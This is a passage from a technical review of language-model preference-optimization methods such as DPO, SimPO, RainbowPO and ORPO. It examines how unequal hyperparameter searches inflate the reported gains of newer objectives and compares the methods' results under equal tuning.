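Meng and colleagues compared the two methods on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with two set-ups for each. In the Base set-ups, they fine-tuned the pretrained model themselves and then trained it on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. In the Instruct set-ups, they started from the developer's chat model, had it write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a small ranking model to pick the best and the worst.

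| Set-up | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Gain | Gain on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

They searched the same four learning rates for every method: $3\times10^{-7}$, $5\times10^{-7}$, $6\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. They listed $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO, and $\beta$ values of 2.0 and 2.5 with $\gamma$ values of 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 for SimPO. They trained every method for one epoch after preliminary tests of one, two and three.

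Tuning the baselines made a difference. After tuning, DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than the later methods IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO in all four set-ups.

SimPO's grid had 48 combinations, four times as many as DPO's, but the extra trials probably don't explain much of its lead over DPO. R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, also had 48 combinations, and SimPO still beat it by 3.6 to 4.8 points. SLiC-HF, an older ranking loss, had 64 and scored below DPO everywhere.

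The range of values searched may matter more than the number tried. Meng and colleagues observed on Mistral-Base that a smaller $\beta$ can raise the win rate, so DPO's best value there may lie below 0.01, the lowest they tried. SimPO's range also turned out to be too narrow. When they repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment using a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the preference pairs, they ran SimPO with $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$, far outside the original grid. Their appendix gives new settings only for SimPO. SimPO then led DPO by 53.7 to 48.2 percent in length-adjusted win rate, but the raw win rates were equal at 47.5 percent, so the lead came from the adjustment for length.

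That lead also depended on the learning rate:

| SimPO's learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | GSM8K, school mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 53.7 | 57.4 |

SimPO would have scored below DPO's 48.2 percent at either of the two lower learning rates. At the highest rate, it beat DPO on chat, but its mathematics score fell by about 20 points. Gemma-2-9B-it was less sensitive to the learning rate. Three rates between $6\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ gave SimPO between 71.0 and 72.4 percent on that model, all above DPO's 67.8.

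There is also direct evidence that changing the loss can help. Meng and colleagues added SimPO's length normalization to DPO, which raised its win rate on Mistral-Base from 15.1 to 21.0 percent, nearly SimPO's level, but lowered it on Mistral-Instruct from 26.8 to 21.7 percent. They attribute the difference to the data, since preferred answers tended to be longer than rejected ones in the Mistral-Base set-up but not in the Mistral-Instruct one.

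### RainbowPO's lead over DPO

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) broke more than ten existing methods into seven components, tested each on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and combined three that helped. The combined method normalizes for length, blends the reference model with a constant margin like SimPO's, and scales each pair's margin by how uncertain the reference model is about the answers. They built the training pairs as Meng and colleagues did in their later experiment, using ArmoRM to rank five answers per prompt.

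| Training length | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | RainbowPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 38.0 | 48.0 | 48.1 |
| 3 epochs | 43.7 | 48.4 | 51.7 |

On AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, RainbowPO's length-controlled win rate was 10.1 points higher than DPO's after one epoch and 8.0 points higher after three. With Llama-3-70B as judge, the lead was 5.9 points after one epoch and 3.8 after three.

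Zhao and colleagues deserve credit for training DPO for the same number of epochs as the other methods, retuning it for the three-epoch comparison, and reporting the components that failed. They list the final settings but not every value they tried. In the three-epoch comparison, DPO used $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-7}$, while SimPO and RainbowPO used $\beta = 10$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

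Differing learning rates are a problem for the component tests. Zhao and colleagues write that they kept the learning rate fixed and searched only over $\beta$ when they added length normalization, but their tables of settings list $3\times10^{-7}$ for plain DPO and $10^{-6}$ for every length-normalized version. The 2.4 points they credit to length normalization therefore come from comparing two losses at different learning rates. Each rate may be the best for its loss, but the paper has no run of plain DPO at $10^{-6}$ to show this.

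One of the steps from DPO to RainbowPO changes the warmup schedule rather than the objective. Zhao and colleagues changed the warmup from 10 percent of the run to 150 updates and gained 1.1 points. The same change took plain DPO from 41.9 to 43.7 percent, with its other listed settings unchanged. Even that gain may be mostly noise. If the batch size was 128, as in Meng and colleagues' experiments, 10 percent of a three-epoch run is about 143 updates, so the two schedules were almost identical.

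DPO's score also differs between the two papers. After one epoch on the same starting model, with data made by the same recipe, DPO reached 48.2 percent in Meng and colleagues' experiment and 38.0 percent in Zhao and colleagues'. That gap is as large as RainbowPO's one-epoch lead over DPO. The two teams sampled answers at different temperatures, and the untrained starting model scored 26.0 percent in one paper and 22.9 percent in the other. These differences in evaluation probably account for some of the ten-point gap, but hardly all of it.

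### How far DPO's own settings move its score

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) kept the objective fixed and varied only the learning rate and $\beta$. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, then trained each with DPO for one epoch on about 259,000 preference pairs from Dolci, the data collection used to train Olmo 3.

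Mahadik and colleagues ran every model through the same nine settings, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and $4\times10^{-6}$ with $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then extended the grid for models where that seemed necessary, for a total of 70 settings. They scored the results on four chat benchmarks and on seven static ones, which test abilities such as mathematics, common sense and following exact instructions.

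One of the chat scores is an Elo rating, which turns a difference of $D$ points between two models into a probability that the higher-rated one wins:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best DPO setting scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, so it would win about 84.5 percent of direct comparisons between the two. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, which corresponds to a 73.3 percent chance of beating it. The worst settings scored below the SFT model. If the 176-point gain is for the best setting, the worst one scored about 119 points below the SFT model.

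These probabilities are for contests between two versions of one model, so they are not comparable with win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. Inverting the formula puts the claimed gains on roughly the same scale. A win rate $p$ against a fixed opponent corresponds to a rating difference of $400\log_{10}\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and subtracting DPO's value from SimPO's gives the gain in Elo-style points.

| Change | Elo-style points |
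|---|---|
| SimPO over DPO, Meng and colleagues' four set-ups | 31 to 75 (converted) |
| RainbowPO over DPO, three epochs | 56 (converted) |
| SimPO at $10^{-6}$ over SimPO at $4\times10^{-7}$ | 105 (converted) |
| DPO over SFT, Meng and colleagues' four set-ups | 100 to 211 (converted) |
| DPO over SFT, Qwen3-4B | 176 |
| Best over worst DPO setting, Qwen3-4B | 295 |

The conversion is crude because it treats a length-controlled win rate as a plain probability of winning, and because the models, judges and opponents all differ. Still, the two estimates of DPO's gain over SFT are similar, which suggests the scales are not wildly different.

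The 295-point spread also overstates what a sensible team would lose, because it is measured from the worst setting and includes learning rates up to $8\times10^{-6}$, eight times the highest rate that Meng and colleagues tried. But published baselines do sometimes use rates above that highest rate, as the one in the ORPO paper did at $5\times10^{-6}$. If a poor setting lowered DPO's score by only a quarter of the full spread, the loss would match SimPO's largest converted gain.

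The best setting depended on the model's size and on the kind of benchmark:

| Qwen3 size | Settings tried | Best for chat (learning rate, $\beta$) | Best for static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | $8\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 10 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.02 | $8\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
| 4B | 18 | $4\times10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $2\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
| 8B | 15 | $4\times10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
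| 14B | 17 | $4\times10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.02 |

At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate for chat was a tenth of the best one for static benchmarks. Nine of these ten winning settings are at an edge of the tested range for learning rate, $\beta$ or both, so better ones may lie outside that range.

Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with a single seed, so some of the 295 points are luck. They also tested the effect of model size only within the Qwen3 family. The choice of judge matters less, because two judge models ranked the nine shared settings very similarly at 1.7 billion parameters and above, although their rankings differed for the smallest model.

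### Why validation loss doesn't find the good settings

Running chat benchmarks for every setting is expensive, and it is tempting to choose the setting with the lowest loss on held-out pairs instead. Mahadik and colleagues measured what that costs with a quantity called regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{chosen score}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

A regret of 0 means the chosen setting was the best one tested, and 1 means it was the worst. Choosing by validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the static ones. For the smallest model, this method picked the worst setting for chat.

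Part of the reason is that losses at different values of $\beta$ are not comparable, as Kruzhilov's runs with matching loss curves illustrated. But even when learning rates were compared only within the same $\beta$, the rank correlation between low loss and a high overall benchmark score ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model's size.

Giving two methods the same number of trials does not guarantee that they are tuned equally well. If a team picks DPO's settings by validation loss and its own method's settings by win rate, DPO is tuned less well even if each method gets 24 runs.

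### Why settings from earlier work make a weak baseline

Many settings that work well for one model or dataset work badly for another. Mahadik and colleagues found the best of nine shared settings for each model, judged by all eleven benchmarks, and applied it to the other sizes. The best setting for the 0.6-billion-parameter model was also the best for the 1.7-billion model (a regret of zero), but the 1.7-billion model's best setting was practically the worst for the 4-billion model (a regret of 0.997). Settings didn't transfer reliably between model families of similar size either. The rankings of the nine settings on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of −0.40, so settings that did well on one tended to do worse on the other.

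They then repeated the nine settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models:

| Regret | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Dolci setting, used on UltraFeedback | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best UltraFeedback setting, used on Dolci | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best of the nine settings on each dataset was the worst on the other. These models did best on Dolci with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 0.01$, and on UltraFeedback with a learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 0.04$.

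Training length, rather than the data's content, may explain some of this. One epoch takes about 2,030 updates on Dolci but only 469 on UltraFeedback. Multiplying the number of updates by the best peak learning rate gives 0.0020 for Dolci and 0.0019 for UltraFeedback, so the larger models may have needed about the same total change in their weights on both datasets. Either way, a learning rate tuned on one dataset can be badly wrong for a dataset of a different size.

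Suppose a team renames DPO, tunes the renamed version on UltraFeedback with Qwen3-8B, and runs the baseline with "the DPO settings from earlier work", which happen to be the best ones for Dolci. The renamed version gets the best of the nine settings and the baseline gets the worst. The paper would report a clear gain for an identical objective, and its description of the baseline would be perfectly true. (How many points the gain would be is another matter. Regret is relative to the spread, so if all nine settings score alike, even a regret of 1.00 costs little.)

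Meng and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion. SimPO's best learning rate was different in each of their four set-ups, and every rate they tried was the best in one of them.

Copying a search range is safer than copying a setting, because the team still tunes on its own model. *SimPER* (2025), which proposes a loss with no hyperparameters, followed SimPO's search strategy for its baselines. It needed to try only four learning rates for its own method, so it searched more settings for SimPO. But a copied range can also be out of date. *SimPER* and *Pre-DPO* (2025), a paper on choosing a better reference model, both limited SimPO's $\beta$ to 2.0 and 2.5, although Meng and colleagues had already moved to 10 in one set-up, so SimPO may itself have become an undertuned baseline.

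*Pre-DPO* searched more widely for DPO. It tested seven values of $\beta$ from 0.005 to 1.0 at one learning rate, then tried four more learning rates for the two best values. That makes 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO, a much smaller imbalance than 12 to 48. A two-stage search can still miss the best combination of $\beta$ and learning rate.

Tuning DPO on the actual model and data need not take very much compute. In Mahadik and colleagues' runs on Dolci, the ranking of settings after about 30 percent of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. For the 4-billion-parameter model, picking the top setting at that point would have given the best final result, while copying the setting chosen for the 1.7-billion-parameter model would have given the worst.

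### Is DPO's own success a product of tuning?

Tuning may have exaggerated the benefit of DPO itself, as well as that of newer objectives. In *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post from around the time SimPO appeared, Kyunghyun Cho wrote that he had a "nagging feeling" that DPO's success comes from luck, randomness and hyperparameter tuning, including early stopping, rather than from DPO or the reasoning behind it.

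Cho's argument starts by giving the reference model a coefficient of its own, here called $\kappa$. Write $m_\theta$ for the trained model's log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the other answer, and $m_{\text{ref}}$ for the same difference under the reference model. The quantity inside the DPO loss becomes

$$\beta\,m_\theta - \kappa\,m_{\text{ref}}$$

and standard DPO sets $\kappa = \beta$. The second term works as a margin that the trained model has to exceed. If the reference model already ranks a pair correctly, the margin is positive and the trained model must widen the gap. If the reference model ranks the pair wrongly, the margin is negative and the trained model can satisfy it while still preferring the worse answer. When $\kappa$ is much larger than $\beta$, Cho concludes, nearly all learning comes from pairs that the model already had right.

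This conclusion doesn't apply to standard DPO, where $\kappa = \beta$ and the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model. The two terms then cancel, so every pair starts with the same weight, whether or not the reference model ranked it correctly. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, whereas Cho suggests it would start close to zero and the model would learn very little, which is true of the simplified hinge loss in the post.

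But the argument does identify a real weakness. Suppose the reference model gives the worse answer a log-probability 60 higher than the better one, and training cuts this lead to 20. The gap $\Delta$ is then 40, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the pair's weight has dropped to 0.02. The pair now has little effect on training, even though the model still prefers the worse answer.

The evidence so far on Cho's suspicion is mixed. DPO beat the SFT model by 6.7 to 14.3 points in all four of Meng and colleagues' set-ups, which luck alone can't easily explain. Early stopping can't easily explain it either, at least if that means picking a lucky checkpoint partway through, because they trained for a full epoch. But those runs were tuned, and Mahadik and colleagues found settings at which DPO made the model worse.

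A stronger test would run the same search for DPO and for a sham version trained on the same pairs with randomly shuffled preference labels, using several seeds and fresh prompts for the final scores. If the sham version did as well as DPO, Cho would be right about luck and tuning. If DPO beat both the sham version and the SFT model across a wide range of settings, the preferences would have to be contributing to the gains.

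Even then, DPO's derivation might not be the reason. To find out, researchers would need to compare DPO with losses that drop the reference model or weight the pairs differently, and tune all of them equally well.

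## What happens when every method gets the same search?

DPO's successors lose most of their lead over it when researchers put about the same effort into tuning each method. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this for preference objectives, using about 651 GPU-days to compare eight of them. One difference remained after tuning: pairwise objectives clearly beat pointwise ones on some tasks.

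### Eight objectives in one pipeline

Four of the objectives are pairwise (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four are pointwise (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). ASFT, or Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning, is closely related to ORPO. It uses one term to raise the odds of the preferred answer and a separate term to lower the odds of the other.

In the main experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat, a collection of about 208,000 dialogues, and started every method from the resulting SFT model. They then trained each method for one epoch on UltraFeedback with the same batch size, warmup and decay. For each objective, they planned to try at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, and report the best setting.

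| Objective | Type | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 26.8 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| IPO | pairwise | 28.2 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.7 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 28.3 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.2 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.2 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.2 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
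| ASFT | pointwise | 20.8 | 13.5 | 4.96 |
| SFT model | | 10.3 | 2.6 | 4.14 |

The pairwise methods are within 1.5 points of one another on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 0.8. The weakest of them is 3.6 points ahead of the best pointwise method. MT-Bench, a set of conversations that another model grades, also separates the two groups, but only narrowly. Kimi K2.5 was the judge there, so the split doesn't depend on using an OpenAI model as the judge.

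Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison on other models and tasks:

| Task and model | DPO | Other pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama 3.2 3B (length-controlled win rate, %) | 11.4 | 10.6 to 11.2 | 10.3 to 10.6 |
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B (win rate, %) | 91.2 | 90.2 to 91.6 | 87.2 to 92.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B (accuracy, %) | 30.2 | 28.9 to 30.0 | 28.4 to 29.4 |
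| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B (accuracy, %) | 32.8 | 31.5 to 32.8 | 30.8 to 31.0 |

The summarization test used 500 Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared each model's summary with a reference summary. At a win rate of 91 percent, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so every method except ASFT is effectively tied. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks with checkable answers, so they don't require a judge model. The two groups' scores overlap at 7 billion parameters, but a gap of half a point separates them at 14 billion.

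On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

### Does any tuned method beat DPO?

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, "all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO". But in their table for Llama 3.1 8B, DPO has the lowest score of the four pairwise methods on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and it trails SimPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard.

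"Similarly" is still defensible because the confidence intervals overlap, but they could also overlap if one method had a real lead of one or two points. The results from the other models support the summary better. DPO came first on the 3-billion-parameter chat task and on mathematics at both sizes, although at 14 billion parameters it was practically level with ORPO. So no method consistently beat DPO, which is a weaker claim than that none beat it.

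The pairwise methods' scores aren't always close, either. On Mistral, IPO had the best length-controlled win rate, but SimPO scored 22.3 percent on Arena-Hard against IPO's 15.9. Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length, and SimPO had a larger search on that model because Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried seven values of $\gamma$. Either could account for some of the gap.

The leads are much smaller than the ones Meng and colleagues reported from a very similar recipe. In their Llama-3-Base set-up, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 0.8 and 2.5 here. Both methods scored higher here on AlpacaEval 2, but DPO improved more, from 18.2 to 26.8 percent, while SimPO went from 22.0 to 27.7. DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.003, less than a third of the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried. The wider search range probably explains some of DPO's improvement,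 but it may not explain all of it, because the two teams used different releases of Llama.

SimPO's lead over DPO shrank on Mistral too. Meng and colleagues had found a gap of 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. In the newer experiment, one pointwise method scored 22.5 percent and the best pairwise method scored 24.5 percent, so DPO and SimPO must both lie between those scores and can differ by at most two points.

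The search was less equal than the plan suggests. For SimPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried only one learning rate and kept $\gamma$ at half of $\beta$, which left seven runs. DPO had 18 because they skipped the lowest learning rate, and NCA had 36. SimPO scored slightly higher than DPO with fewer than half as many runs. On mathematics, DPO scored higher, although the listed ranges imply 24 settings for DPO and at least 264 for SimPO if the team ran every combination.

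DPO might also score higher with a wider search. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO and IPO both did best at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the highest in the grid. Gorbatovski and colleagues had skipped the lowest rate because both methods kept getting worse as the rate fell, but that is also a reason to try rates above $10^{-6}$. On Mistral, six of the eight objectives, including DPO, did best at the lowest rate. Each setting was trained only once, so a one-point difference between two best scores could easily come from the seed.

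Still, this search is far more even than those in many papers that propose new objectives. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates for DPO, or nine combinations per model. It lists 45 combinations for SimPO, 45 for its modified DPO and 48 for its modified SimPO.

### What ORPO and ASFT gained from a separate SFT stage and a tuned β

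The ORPO and ASFT results in these tables are for modified versions of the methods. Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to combine SFT and preference training in one stage, and ASFT works the same way. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the SFT part into a separate stage and added a $\beta$ parameter to both losses.

They tested the separate stage on Llama 3.1 8B, using only UltraFeedback for both stages, and DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.4 percent.

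| Training | ORPO (%) | ASFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, from the pretrained model | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Separate SFT stage, SFT term still in the loss | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| Separate SFT stage, SFT term removed | 24.1 | 16.4 |

Adding an SFT stage didn't help by itself. The gain came only when they also removed the SFT term from the preference loss.

Some algebra shows why that term is redundant. Both methods score an answer by its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the length-averaged probability. The logistic function undoes the log-odds, so $\sigma\big(\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\big) = p$, and the preference part of ASFT simplifies to

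$$-\log p_w - \log(1 - p_l)$$

The first term is already the fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. ORPO's preference part is the same expression plus a correction:

$$-\log p_w - \log(1-p_l) + \log\big(p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)\big)$$

Adding a separate SFT term therefore rewards imitating the preferred answers twice. This redundancy explains why the methods don't need the term, but it hardly explains why ORPO scores more than ten points lower with it. Perhaps the extra push to imitate preferred answers outweighs the part of the loss that separates them from rejected ones.

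The second change was to multiply the log-odds by a tunable $\beta$, which is fixed at 1 in the original losses. With the learning rate held at its best value for $\beta = 1$, tuning $\beta$ raised the win rate on Llama 3.1 8B by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. Without this change, ORPO would have finished about two points behind DPO in the main table instead of 1.4 ahead. The effect was largest on summarization, where ASFT gained 43.4 points. That implies a win rate of only about 44 percent at $\beta = 1$, not far above the SFT model's 36 percent, so ASFT in its original form would have appeared to barely work for summaries.

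When Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of UltraChat data used in the separate SFT stage, most methods needed only 5 to 10 percent of it to reach at least 95 percent of their full-data score. With less than that, DPO and IPO held up best, possibly because they use a reference model. However, the team reused the settings that had worked best with the full dataset instead of retuning them, so this experiment favours methods whose settings transfer to smaller datasets.

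### Why might pairwise objectives do better?

Length normalization is an obvious suspect, because Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't apply it uniformly. They kept it only where the original method had it, which means in SimPO, ORPO and ASFT. Two of the four pairwise methods therefore use it and only one of the pointwise methods. Splitting the Llama 3.1 8B results by normalization rules it out as the main cause:

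| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| With length normalization | SimPO 27.7, ORPO 28.3 | ASFT 20.8 |
| Without length normalization | DPO 26.8, IPO 28.2 | APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO, 23.2 each |

The gap appears in both rows. ORPO and ASFT are the cleanest comparison because they use the same log-odds, the same normalization and a tuned $\beta$. ORPO scores 7.4 points higher than ASFT.

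Gorbatovski and colleagues also built and tested pairwise and pointwise versions of two other scores on mathematics. One score comes from AlphaPO, which generalizes SimPO's per-token score, and the other from a variant of DPO that measures drift with the forward KL divergence. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the pairwise version beat the pointwise one by 2.4 points with AlphaPO's score and by 0.9 with the forward-KL score. At 7 billion parameters, the leads were only 0.2 and 0.3.

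They conclude that the choice between pairwise and pointwise matters most and that the score is secondary. But at 14 billion parameters, the pairwise version of forward-KL reached only 28.4 percent, below all four standard pointwise methods, so a bad score can evidently hurt performance more than a pointwise loss does. Tuning may explain part of that deficit, because the forward-KL runs at this size used a single learning rate, $5\times10^{-7}$, while seven of the eight standard methods did best at $3\times10^{-7}$.

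The gap needs an explanation, since DPO and several pointwise losses share a gradient direction when $\beta$ is close to zero. Gorbatovski and colleagues propose one based on how the losses treat a prompt's average score. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the scores of the two answers. A pairwise loss has the form $\phi(r_w - r_l)$, so its derivatives with respect to the two scores cancel:

$$\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial r_w} + \frac{\partial\phi}{\partial r_l} = \phi'(r_w - r_l) - \phi'(r_w - r_l) = 0$$

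Raising both scores by the same amount changes nothing, and the loss gives the model no reason to do it. A pointwise loss has separate terms for the two answers. For ASFT with $\beta = 1$, the derivatives add up to

$$\big(\sigma(r_w) - 1\big) + \sigma(r_l)$$

which is zero only if $r_w = -r_l$. At any other scores, the loss also pushes the prompt's average up or down.

Suppose the better answer scores 3 and the worse one 1, so the model already ranks them correctly. A pairwise logistic loss pushes the first up and the second down with equal force, 0.12 each. ASFT pushes the first up with a force of 0.05 and the second down with 0.73, so it mostly lowers the worse answer's score even though the ranking is already correct.

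According to the hypothesis, removing these prompt-level offsets uses capacity that the model could have spent on pairs it still ranks wrongly. A small model on a hard task has too little capacity to remove the offsets, so both kinds of loss should do about equally well. The same should be true on an easy task, where the model has enough capacity to remove the offsets and still learn the pairs. Pointwise losses should fall behind only between these extremes, where the model can remove the offsets but then has too little capacity left for the hard pairs.

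A toy experiment reproduced this pattern. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units to rank pairs of numbers, tuned the learning rate for each loss, and averaged over 1,000 seeds. In one version of the data, they added a constant to both answers' scores for half of the prompts. Without the constant, all the losses were equally accurate. With it, accuracy was similar across losses at one hidden unit, higher for pairwise than pointwise losses at three, and similar again above four. The pointwise losses also removed more of the constant, as predicted.

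The evidence from language models is thinner. In the Llama 3.1 8B models, scores varied more from prompt to prompt after pairwise training, which fits the hypothesis, but the results for the 3-billion-parameter models were mixed. More importantly, nobody measured difficulty independently. Gorbatovski and colleagues call a task intermediate when a gap appears and easy or hard when it doesn't, so the chat results can't test the hypothesis by themselves. A real test would require predicting the model size at which the gap should close on a given dataset, then training models above and below that size.

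The statistical support for the gap is also weaker than it looks. Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways of dividing eight methods into two groups of four, and counted how many give a difference at least as large as the real one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, only the real division did on each of the four metrics, which gives $p = 1/70 \approx 0.014$. But all four metrics score the same trained models, so the four results aren't independent. The test also treats each score as exact. At 3 billion parameters, the real division again gave the largest difference on Arena-Hard and the raw AlpacaEval win rate, about 1.5 points, but the length-controlled win rate gave $p = 0.057$ and MT-Bench showed no gap.

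In its lay summary for the ICML conference, the same team claims more cautiously that methods comparing two answers directly "tended to work better", especially at medium difficulty. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, and it covers only training on a fixed set of pairs.

### Length-normalized DPO and the Tülu 3 sweep

Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't test DPO with length normalization. The idea is to divide each log-ratio by the answer's length:

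$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\frac{\rho_w}{|y_w|} - \beta\frac{\rho_l}{|y_l|}\right)$$

Unlike SimPO, this method keeps the reference model. Meng and colleagues had found that the method helped in one Mistral set-up and hurt in another. It became popular after it was used to train Tülu 3, a family of openly documented chat models based on Llama 3.1.

They based the choice on a small sweep in *Tulu 3* (2024). Starting from an early SFT checkpoint with an average benchmark score of 55.7, they trained on UltraFeedback with four algorithms:

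| Algorithm | Trials | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8, 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5, 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8, 53.4, 55.2, 55.7, 56.1, 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO beat the starting checkpoint, but it had six trials while DPO had one. Those six trials averaged 54.1, about a point below DPO's only run. At the same learning rate and $\beta$, cutting length-normalized DPO's training from three epochs to one raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3, a much larger difference than the gap between the two methods. DPO's only run lasted three epochs, so this sweep doesn't show what DPO would have scored after one.

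None of this makes length-normalized DPO a bad choice, since the team needed a recipe that worked and found one. But later work treats the choice as a recommendation. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, adopted length-normalized DPO because the team had chosen it, and used $\beta = 5$ for seven of its eight models.

The sweep probably also underestimated SimPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a study of training on pairs of answers from weak models, ran SimPO on Tülu 3's SFT model with four combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and two dataset sizes. The best result improved on the SFT model by 5.2 points on average, about one point less than DPO's gain. With two trials, SimPO had made an earlier checkpoint three to four points worse. The data also differ, so the larger search may explain only part of the difference.

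### Is being easy to tune a kind of progress?

Someone who can do only a few runs needs to know more than each method's best score. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for the method that gives good results over a wide range of settings. They used roughly 86,000 GPU-hours to compare DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO.

They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on preference pairs from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and tested it on prompts from a different dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model graded the answers. At their best settings, DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO had average rewards within 0.05 of each other, with DPO at 1.6. SimPO beat the SFT model on about 64 percent of prompts, compared with 62 percent for length-normalized DPO and 61 percent for DPO, and its answers were 23 percent shorter than DPO's.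 Length-normalized DPO stayed closest to the SFT model, with a KL divergence 26 percent below DPO's, while SimPO's was 21 percent below.

The methods differed more when they weren't using their best settings. Ahrabian and colleagues also compared runs at the 75th percentile, which were better than three quarters of the same method's runs. DPO beat SimPO on 47.5 percent of prompts when both used their best settings and on 44.3 percent at the 75th percentile. SimPO and length-normalized DPO also did better on average, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend starting with SimPO, with $\beta$ of 1.0 or 1.5 and $\gamma$ around 1.2.

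Their case for counting this as progress is strong. Most users can't run a large grid search, so their results depend on how well a method performs at typical settings. Suppose two objectives reach the same peak, but one gets there in three trials and the other needs thirty. The first is an improvement for almost everyone who trains models, even though a comparison of best scores would show no difference.

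Robustness is hard to measure because the distribution of scores depends on the grid. Ahrabian and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.5 for DPO, a fiftyfold range, but only between 1.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. The wider range is bound to include some bad settings. They extended each range until the results levelled off or became erratic, which is reasonable but doesn't make the ranges equally wide. If they had tried DPO only between 0.03 and 0.075, the same 2.5-fold range as SimPO, it might have looked robust too.

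Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted all their Llama runs and found that methods with a reference model, including DPO, were generally more stable than those without one and less likely to deteriorate at extreme settings. This is nearly the opposite of the other team's view on whether DPO or SimPO is easier to tune, though each team may be right about its own grid and model.

Even when a method is robust on one model, its default settings may also not work on another. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' Qwen2.5 runs, SimPO's best $\beta$ was 20 at both model sizes, far from the recommended 1.0 or 1.5.

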